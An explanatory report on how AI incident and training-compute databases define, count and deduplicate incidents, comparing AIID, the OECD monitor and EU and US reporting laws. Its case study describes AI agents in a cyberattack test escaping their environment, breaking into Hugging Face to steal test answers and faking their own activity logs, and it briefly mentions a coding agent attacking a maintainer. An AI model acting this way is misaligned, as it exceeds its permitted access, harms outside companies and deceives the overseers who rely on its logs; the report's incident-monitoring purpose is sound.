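# Building consistent databases of AI incidents and training compute

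## What incident and compute databases record, and what they are used for

An AI incident database records events in which an AI system contributed to harm or, in some databases, nearly did. A training-compute database lists AI models and the amount of computation used to train each one. Governments, researchers and journalists use incident databases to see which harms are growing, and compute databases to track how fast developers are scaling up their systems. Several laws also use training compute to determine which developers have extra safety duties.

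Neither kind of database can draw on official reports like those used to compile unemployment or road-death statistics. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that only the European Union, California and New York had passed AI-specific incident-reporting requirements by May 2026. Those requirements are narrow, and none obliges the authorities to publish the reports they receive. The people who maintain the databases therefore rely on news stories, company announcements, court filings and their own estimates, which differ in coverage, detail and how soon they appear.

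### Two sample entries

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The AI Incident Database lists this event as Incident 1543, which its editors compiled from four reports. A report is one account of an event, such as a news article, a court filing or a company notice, and an incident is the event itself. Each incident's entry has a number, a title and a date, and lists the organisations and people involved. For example, the entry for Incident 1510, in which hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot, lists Meta as the chatbot's developer and deployer, and the retailer Sephora among those harmed.

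Each entry in a compute database describes a model. Epoch AI, for example, lists the training compute of Grok 4, a language model from xAI, as about 5×10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A chip performing a quadrillion of these per second would need almost 16,000 years to reach that total, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips. When a developer does not publish a total, researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the hardware and the length of the training run.

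### Who keeps the main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit organisation. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. By spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, AIID had received 5,866 submissions, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across rather than searching systematically for incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it held just over 750 incidents. In spring 2026 it held 1,460. In mid-November 2026 the highest entry number on its home page was 1828, which indicates only its approximate size.

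The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIM uses Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then select the relevant groups and write the entries, as OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. AIM also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not. In spring 2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 6 December the combined total on OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had reached about 19,660.

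Charlie Pownall, a British communications adviser, started the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository in 2019. As the name suggests, a public dispute over a simple automated system can qualify. Paeth and colleagues group it with AIID and AIM as projects that index similar public reports with their own methods.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's reports under five schemes, including severity of harm and type of risk (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It collects no incidents of its own. Because charts from the tracker and AIID are based on the same events, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

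Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021, maintains the most widely used record of training compute. Its models database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems from 1950 to the present. Besides compute, it records each system's parameter count (the number of values adjusted during training), training dataset size, cost and hardware.

### Why the totals cannot be added or compared

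In spring 2026 AIM was ten times the size of AIID, with 14,530 entries against 1,460. Excluding hazards, the ratio was still more than six to one. AIM is also growing much faster, by about 33 entries a day between 18 September and 6 December 2026, while AIID's entry numbers advanced by about two a day between the end of July and mid-November. The two databases count different things, so the difference in size does not mean that AIID misses nine out of ten harms that AIM records.

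Part of the difference is scope. AIM's entries for the first days of December 2026 include a speech by the head of MI6 about catastrophic risks, an appeal by Bill Gates to the US Congress and Tesla's plans for autonomous driving, all of which AIM classes as hazards. AIID records harms that have yet to occur separately from incidents, as "issues". Removing AIM's hazards still does not make the two databases match, because AIID's definition of an incident includes near misses, many of which the OECD's scheme would class as hazards.

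The databases also differ in what they count as a single incident. AIID has one entry for the obstructed ambulance in Austin, while AIM has two that appear to cover it. The first, OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026), dates from 2 March and also includes a separate event in which someone shot at another robotaxi. The second, OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), followed eight weeks later, when city officials called a public meeting. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage tends to be recorded as a new event. A Taiwanese fraud ring that used voice-changing software to pose as women on dating sites also seems to have two AIM entries. One is OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Used in Major Romance Scam in Taipei* (2026), from August, when the authorities were auctioning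 the ring's Ferrari. The other dates from early September, when prosecutors indicted 57 people.

AIID's editors sometimes put many events under one incident number instead. Incident 1547 covers 13 robotaxis that drove into closed motorway construction zones in two states over five weeks. The Taiwanese ring, with more than 20,000 alleged victims, is also recorded as a single incident.

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM and AIID for cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or had failed to discourage it. AIM produced 77 matches and AIID 12. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, AIM's matches came down to three individual cases. AIID's contained six, though these include suicidal thoughts as well as acts. The number of AIID entries was also a poor measure of harm. A language model estimated that the 12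 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of them from two entries that described whole populations of users or chatbots.

The totals can't be added together because the databases overlap. The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's chatbot is Incident 1510 in AIID and also has an AIM entry, OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), so a sum would count it twice. Adding the MIT tracker would count AIID's reports a second time.

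Even within one database, the change in the total is not a reliable count of new incidents. The OECD monitor showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards on 15 September 2026 and about 17,048 three days later, a fall of about 581. New entries kept arriving in between, so older ones must have been deleted, merged or reclassified.

### The three components of a raw count

Suppose that someone has cleaned a database of duplicates and fixed its scope. The number of incidents in a given year would still depend on three quantities multiplied together:

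recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm enters the record

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much a system is used, how much harm it causes per use, and how much of that harm is recorded. Epidemiologists call the amount of use exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. For a harm to be recorded, somebody must notice it, connect it to an AI system and tell a journalist or a court, and the story must then be added to the database. If the count doubles, the system may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or newspapers may be covering its harms twice as often.

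In the self-harm case, use, harm and recorded incidents grew at very different rates. From published user numbers and figures released by OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and about 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations therefore grew about 1.7-fold while use tripled, and the share of bad responses fell from 60% to roughly 33%. Over the same two years, the matching entries in AIM rose from eight to 77. If the estimates are right, the number of entries per harmful conversation rose between five and six times, which reflects changes in coverage and duplication rather than in how the chatbots behaved.

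Those estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, including the role-playing "companion" services popular with teenagers, where the pattern may well be different. In a simulation that accounted for the uncertainties, 59% of runs showed use rising and harm per use falling. About 10% showed harm per use rising, and the rest were inconclusive. Still, the gap between a 1.7-fold and a nearly tenfold increase is wide enough that the raw count would be misleading under most reasonable assumptions.

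Calculating a rate of AI incidents requires data on how much AI is used, which few AI companies publish. Airlines know how far they carry their passengers, so safety analysts can divide deaths by passenger miles. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* reports that this rate has fallen 81-fold since 1970. The OECD's monitor instead gives AI incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news, and reports that this share has gone down even as incidents seem to attract more attention. This percentage adjusts for growth in AI news coverage but not for growth in AI use. Training compute doesn't measure use either. It measures the computation used to build a model, and a model that took a lot of compute to train may have few users.

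### Early warning and trend analysis

People use these records for two purposes. One is to learn what is happening now or predict what will happen next. For example, a regulator might watch for a new kind of fraud, or an analyst might forecast how large next year's models will be. These users need recent data most and can tolerate fairly messy records. If AIM lists the same voice-cloning scam twice within a month, a bank's fraud team still gets the warning.

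For this purpose, AIID is often slow to add incidents. Its editors added 148 entries in May, June and July 2026, including one about a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. For compute, forecasters want the dataset to include the latest large models, because small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over five years, fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by about 1,000, and sixfold growth would multiply it by nearly 7,800.

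Others want to know whether things are getting better or worse over several years. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in government, industry and research, and found a consistent demand for this kind of answer. It requires data gathered in the same way throughout. Suppose a town has measured its temperature on a roof in the centre since 1950, and in 1990 the weather service moves the thermometer to a grass field at the airport, where the air is on average one degree cooler. The yearly averages drop by a degree, although the town's climate has not changed. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's weather at the airport can ignore the move and use the newest readings, but a climate researcher has to estimate the drop and remove it before plotting the trend from 1950 to today. A series is consistent if all its changes come from what is measured and none from how it is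 measured. A change caused by the way of measuring, like the drop in 1990, is called a break.

Incident databases often change how they collect incidents. AIID's editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that they describe as growing. Its coverage also depends on what they research. In the batch from May to July 2026, at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because an editor who had noticed reports of faked election videos there searched back through the local press. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country. AIM's method also changed in November 2024, when the OECD replaced its earlier machine-learning classifiers with large language models.

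Published trends seldom account for any of this. TIME magazine used an AI tool to sort incidents and reported that cases of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. Some of that rise is surely real, because faking a face or a voice became much easier in those years, but nobody can tell how much from the count alone. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more cautious. It divides AIM's stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Using shares cancels out any growth in reporting that affects all themes equally, but a theme can lose share even as its incidents multiply if another theme is growing faster.

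Database maintainers can fix some inconsistencies by relabeling old records to match new ones. The OECD is re-annotating the entries it collected before November 2024 with its current method, and the MIT team plans to reclassify AIID's full set of reports when it changes to a newer language model. Relabeling doesn't add stories that the earlier collection missed, so the early years may still appear to have had fewer incidents than they did.

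## Deciding which events count as incidents

A database's definition of an incident is hard to undo, because relabelling can't recover events that the editors rejected. The three main databases each define an incident differently, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written two more definitions for the events that companies must report.

### How the databases define an incident

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. AIID defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or came close to doing so. Because the definition includes the word "allegedly", the editors don't have to prove what happened, which they could seldom do from news stories.

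The OECD requires harm that has actually occurred. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led to it, directly or indirectly, and it must be of one of four kinds:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

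AIAAIC counts a sudden event as an incident if it has become public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and caused harm or could have. Read literally, "sudden" excludes a benefits system that has underpaid people for ten years, although AIAAIC might still list it as a controversy. The OECD's definition could include it, because it covers circumstances and series of events as well as single events.

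Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse notices before giving it. AIID and AIAAIC could both record this as an incident. Under the OECD's definition it is only a hazard, because the patient came to no harm.

### What the laws require companies to report

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and its list of harms deliberately follows the OECD's closely. The European Commission (2025) writes in its draft guidance that incident monitoring under the Act should match the OECD's framework wherever possible. But the Act sets a higher bar, requiring harm to health or property to be serious and disruption of infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible. Its list also omits harm to communities, labour rights and intellectual property rights. Many OECD incidents are too mild to count under the Act, though nearly every serious incident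 under the Act would also be an OECD incident.

Two groups of companies have to report serious incidents in the EU. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out procedures the second group can follow to meet its duties.

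California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to developers of "frontier" models, which the laws identify by the amount of training compute. They share one definition of a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California text, which has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
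- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, after a model has helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
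- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests that aim to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the deception category applies before anyone has been harmed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. New York's original definition set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the state replaced it with California's definition in 2026.

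The European and American definitions overlap, but each covers events that the other leaves out. A hiring program that unlawfully rejects older applicants could be a serious incident in the EU because it breaches fundamental-rights law, but none of the three states would require a report, since nobody is physically hurt. A model's deception of its developer may be reportable in California, but in the EU only if it leads to harm.

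| Definition | Who must report | Harms that qualify | Do near misses count? | Deadline | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Nobody; anyone may submit | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment | Yes | None | No duty |
| OECD | Nobody; AIM collects news | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No; AIM lists them as hazards | None | No duty |
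| AIAAIC | Nobody; anyone may submit | Public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Yes | None | No duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
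| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Same as Article 73 | No | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | The four categories of critical safety incident | Only deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
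| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that an incident occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 1 January 2027 |

The Article 73 dates are easy to get wrong because older guidance gives August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's start dates, postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. It does not mention Article 73, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no high-risk systems to cover until the postponed rules start. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting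 duty itself.

The New York deadline and start date come from the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), which became law in March. The 72-hour limit in Illinois comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that most of that act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, therefore, only Article 55 and SB 53 bind any company.

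### One event under each definition

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in an environment without internet access, but the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, were responsible.

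The event fits all three databases' definitions. An outside company suffered a real but limited loss, and nobody disputes that AI systems were involved. Under the OECD's definition, the event most plausibly counts as harm to property, which makes it an incident rather than a hazard. AIAAIC also requires an event to be public, and this one met that condition only when Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

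California officials decided that SB 53 did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had gone through the definition in July and were less certain. Three of the four categories fail because nobody was hurt and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. That leaves deception, where every part of the test must be met:

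- **Deceiving the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers. They may simply have tried every available way to solve the task, however, and in July no public evidence showed that they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test of that behaviour.** This part is arguably met. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not set out to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.
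- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to meet, because a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This is further evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it does little to settle the question of catastrophic risk. A database entry that said "no evidence of concealment" in July would have needed revision in September.

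OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Article 73 could not have required this, because the duties for high-risk systems had not begun. Article 55 might have required it, if the intrusion counted as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The notification doesn't show that Article 55 applied, since companies sometimes report events as a precaution.

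The reporting duties in New York and Illinois had not started either. If the intrusion had happened in January 2027, OpenAI would have been subject to the same definition in all three states, with 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Officials in each state could still have interpreted the definition differently.

This event would therefore appear in official reports in the EU but not in California, even though a Californian company caused it. Mission Local adds that similar intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's agents also fell outside SB 53. A low number of reports to California is thus weak evidence that frontier models are behaving safely.

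Arnold and Llerena argue that the threshold defeats the purpose of reporting. Authorities need reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer or poses a greater risk, but under these laws a company has to report only if it already knows. GovAI's policy brief also recommends that the laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. California's emergency office defends the narrower scope, saying that the legislature never intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The narrower scope is reasonable for an office that has to review each report and perhaps act on it, but it makes the reports a poor basis for measuring trends.

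### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well reporting criteria pick out the events that matter. They drew up eight criteria for escalating an incident, which in their scheme means treating it as something that needs international coordination. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the event?
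2. Does the event fall into an excluded area, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control? Any of these leads straight to escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
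6. Does containing it require cooperation across borders?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The team applied the criteria to ten incidents and then varied the details to see when the result changed. Five incidents led to escalation: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and the seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda. Two led to a lower-level alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

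The other three cases did not meet the criteria. In an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part. Israel's reported use of AI to select targets fell under the military exclusion. OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but while AI could have helped to detect the danger, it was not one of the causes. Excluding these cases may be right for deciding on an international response. However, a researcher might want to study any of them, so a database has good reason to keep them and record why they did not meet the criteria.

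The criteria worked best for single, severe events with a clear cause, such as the hacking campaign. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were escalated only because the assessors grouped many small harms and judged them together. Even then, on the existing severity scales, which describe distress and loss of dignity poorly, both scored three in several categories but neither reached the required four in any. The decision to escalate them therefore relied partly on the assessors' judgement.

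Gomez and colleagues identify four features of the EU Act and SB 53 that are likely to cause under-detection. One is the requirement that harm be confirmed. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with them. The World Health Organization avoids this problem for the most dangerous diseases. Countries must report any case of smallpox, for example, whether or not it has spread.

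Some thresholds are also difficult for companies to apply. Developers have no agreed way to measure "serious harm" to health, or to use their own data to detect breaches of fundamental-rights law. SB 53's catastrophic-risk figures are clear, but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below them. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, uses more moderate figures, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

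The other two features concern what counts as one incident. The laws generally assess incidents one at a time, so many small harms with the same cause can escape notice. They also treat each incident as a distinct event, which leaves out continuous harm.

The test doesn't show how many incidents the laws miss. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases to cover different types of risk, so the finding that half led to escalation can't be generalized to all incidents. They also applied criteria they had designed themselves, and another team might have judged some cases differently. Their points about confirmed harm and high thresholds are more reliable because anyone can check them against the laws.

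### What to count as one incident

Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most people would still call it one incident, because the agents had the same developer, target and purpose. Its date is less obvious. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, the intrusion took place between June and July, and the public heard about it in mid-July. These dates are all in 2026, so the choice between them doesn't affect a yearly count. But if a system starts to fail in November and reaches the news in February, the choice of date determines which year the incident is counted in.

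The European Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, does not define them. An incident might end when the provider fixes the system, when the harm stops, or when the victims have received compensation. It is safer to store these dates separately and mark each as known, estimated or unknown. A trend over several years should use the date on which the harm began, while an early-warning chart can use the date of detection or publication.

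Repeated failures are harder to count. AIID has one entry for the 13 robotaxis that drove into closed construction zones. That is the right number for counting software faults, but 13 is better for estimating the danger to road workers. A database can support both uses by giving each occurrence its own record and linking the records into a group. DORA similarly requires financial firms to add up incidents with the same root cause.

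Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical, capability and contextual root causes, and allow a different time window for each. The wider the grouping, the lower the count: the test intrusions by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's agents are separate incidents if each company is responsible for its own failure, but they could form one group under a broad heading such as "agent left its test environment". A sensible default is to start a new group when the cause or the responsible organisation changes, or when a failure returns after the operator has fixed it. Whatever the rule, editors should write it down and apply it to old records as well as new ones. (Merging several reports of the same occurrence is a separate task.)

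One model can harm many people. At the peak of the deepfake episode, Grok users were producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. An editor could count every image, every victim, every user who made an image, or the single product feature that made the images possible. Road-safety statistics count crashes and casualties separately, and an incident database can do something similar. It would count the Grok episode as one group of incidents and record the estimated numbers of images and victims in separate fields, as ranges if necessary. Analysts could then see whether the number of people harmed rose with the number of incidents.

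This approach fails when harm has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call such cases "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI figures suggesting that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental-health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused these signs, and even where it contributed, there may be no single event to record. A single entry for the whole group would hide the scale, while 500,000 entries would far outnumber everything else in the database.

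Banks track their losses from routine fraud and raise an alarm when these exceed a set limit. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating standing harms the same way. The database would regularly record how common each harm is, and only an abnormal rise would count as an incident. AI companies don't yet publish the data this would require. OpenAI has measured signs of mental-health crises, and Anthropic has measured how often conversations could seriously weaken a user's ability to think and act independently. These were occasional studies, and they measured different things.

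### One narrow definition or a broad intake

Database maintainers can handle these differences in two ways. They can adopt a narrow, shared definition, such as the EU's "serious incident", and record only events that meet it. Or they can record a wide range of events and label each with details such as whether harm occurred, how severe it was and which legal definitions the event meets. Users can then select the records that fit a narrower definition.

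With a broad intake, part of the entry for the Hugging Face intrusion might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | Yes, to an outside company |
| Deaths or injuries | None reported |
| Property damage | Limited, well under $1 billion |
| AI involvement | Confirmed by the developer |
| Setting | Internal test, including an unreleased model |
| Deception of the developer | Some evidence: faked activity logs (added after August 2026) |
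| OECD incident | Yes, in the coder's judgement |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | No, according to a state official (10 August 2026) |
| EU serious incident | Unclear; OpenAI notified the authorities |

An analyst who selected every record in which harm occurred would get a series close to the OECD's, and adding near misses would bring it closer to AIID's. To match the American state laws, the analyst would select deaths, injuries and property damage above the laws' thresholds, then review the deception cases by hand.

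A narrow definition gives editors fewer events to research and lets statisticians in different countries compare their totals directly, provided everyone interprets words such as "serious" in the same way. Its main drawback is that excluded events go unrecorded. If California extended SB 53 to near misses in 2028, as critics want, a database built on the present definition would have no near misses from before 2028 to compare with later ones. Small numbers are also a problem, because a series that includes only disasters with more than 50 victims might stay at zero for years and give a government very little evidence of whether the risk was growing.

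A broad intake takes more work, and AIID's experience suggests that editors may not keep up. The database hosts several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues none of them covers all its incidents. Users may read an empty field as a "no", so each flag needs a separate value for "unknown". Reporting of minor events also varies more with media interest than reporting of deaths does, so the broad total is a less reliable guide to trends than the narrow series within it. Journalists are likely to quote the broad total anyway, because it is the largest number.

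If an editor marks an event as a critical safety incident and the developer did not report it, the entry amounts to an accusation that the developer broke the law. The entry should therefore show whether an authority or an editor applied this legal flag, and which version of the law they used. Editors can lower the risk by recording facts, such as the number of people injured, and letting users apply the legal test.

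Where reporting is compulsory, collecting a wide range of incidents makes more work for companies and authorities. Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate about whether companies should report every incident and near miss, which could reveal harms that look trivial one by one but would also create a lot of paperwork. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching detail to severity, with a short notice for a wide range of events and a full account for the worst. But short notices may leave database editors without enough information. The state laws require little more than a date, a brief description and the reason the incident qualifies, which is too little to fill in most of the flags.

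For a public database that aims to show trends, the broad intake is usually worth the extra work, because users can filter broad records into a narrower series but can't recover events that were left out. A reasonable minimum is that each record must describe something that has happened, with an AI system allegedly involved in harm or a near miss. That would exclude the speeches and product plans that AIM lists as hazards. A small team could record the dates, the kind of harm, the number of people affected and the AI system's role for every event, and complete the remaining flags only for the severe ones.

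## Turning many reports into one coded record

Once editors have settled on a definition, they turn articles, court filings and company notices into a table with one row per incident. They collect the reports, link those about the same event, set aside articles that describe no particular event, and fill in and code the fields of each record. They then check the coding and store the source of every value. Careful coding doesn't fix mistakes made in earlier steps. If editors create separate records from two articles about one crash, the table will list that crash twice, even if both records are coded accurately.

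### Collecting the reports

Editors need their own copy of each report, because web pages change and disappear. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask AIID's editors to save each report's full text, web address, publication date and retrieval date. Editors record the date of the incident separately.

Keeping a list of the places searched also helps later users see what the team could have found. *The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR; Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures and security flaws in AI agents, which are systems that act through tools, for example by running code or sending email. Its team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, software-vulnerability notices, company disclosures and court records, and found 602 candidates. They quarantined another 52 leads because they could not retrieve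 a source to support them. The team excludes these leads from its statistics but can admit them if evidence turns up.

### Linking reports of the same event

AIM links reports automatically. Once Event Registry has grouped the articles, OECD software converts a summary of each new event into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and finds the ten events already in the monitor whose summaries have the most similar embeddings. A language model then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them, and if not, AIM creates a new entry.

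This comparison could in principle link new articles to a story from several months earlier, but the OECD warns that articles published after the four-day window are still likely to become a separate event. A death, the family's lawsuit and a later settlement could therefore produce three AIM entries.

AIID sets no time limit for linking reports to an incident, because people do the linking. Before creating an incident, editors search the existing ones for the names, places, court cases and distinctive phrases in the new report. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors file a second outlet's article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response under the original incident. An editor who can't tell whether two reports describe the same event should keep the new one and ask for a review.

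Human editing is slower and can still lead to double counting. The AIID rules allow one entry for a campaign and separate entries for events within it, if both are useful and well supported. A disinformation campaign might have one entry, and a particularly damaging fake video from it might have another. This helps people find the video, but an analyst who adds up the entries will count it twice. As with the 13 robotaxis, linking the entries would let analysts choose whether to count whole campaigns or the events within them.

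Software can speed up the search for matches. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a copy of AIID from October 2024, which held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The researchers trained small language models on three-quarters of the reports, so that a report and its incident would have similar embeddings. They used half of the remaining reports to tune the models and the other 475 to test them. For each test report, a model ranked the existing incidents by similarity.

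The best model ranked the correct incident among its top three for 98.2% of the 475 test reports. Judging by the ranking scores, the correct incident came first about 95% of the time. Top-three accuracy fell to 77.2% when the model saw only titles, and a conventional keyword search reached 58.4%. Russo and colleagues also added the training reports in date order to imitate a growing database. Accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, although it dipped to 88.3% in between.

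A tool this accurate would be useful for showing an editor three likely matches, but it could not replace the editor. Editors also have to decide whether a report describes a new incident, and the test did not cover this because every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. A ranking always has a top result, even when nothing matches. The test may also have been easier than real work because AIID's editors write an incident's description from its reports, possibly including the one being tested.

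Kumar and colleagues proposed links between candidates that shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, that matched on company and date, or that had similar titles. A curator then reviewed every proposed link and made the final decision. Merging removed 115 of the 602 candidates, or 19%, and left 487 records. The team also wrote rules for when to keep related events separate. For example, if researchers disclose a security flaw and criminals later exploit it, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm.

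Editors should be able to undo merges and splits, because a wrong merge hides an event and a wrong split counts one event twice. AIR keeps the link between each original candidate and its final record. When AIID's editors merge two incidents, they redirect the retired incident number to the surviving entry, so old references to it still work.

### Separating single events from articles about a pattern

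Many articles about AI harm describe a general problem, sometimes with several cases as examples. Mengesha and colleagues call these "composite narratives". Their search for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm shows that such articles can strongly distort a count.

AIM doesn't offer a bulk download, so the researchers exported its results in batches of up to 100. They limited the results to US incidents that involved chatbots or generated content and led to death, injury or psychological harm. They then used a language model to search this set for matches. Removing composite narratives and duplicates reduced the matches from eight to one individual case for 2024, and from 77 to three for 2025.

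The AIID search matched two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six described individual cases and three reported safety tests in which a chatbot gave harmful answers. The other three were composite narratives: a warning from the American Psychological Association about the companion service Character.AI, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

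| Count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| AIID, estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

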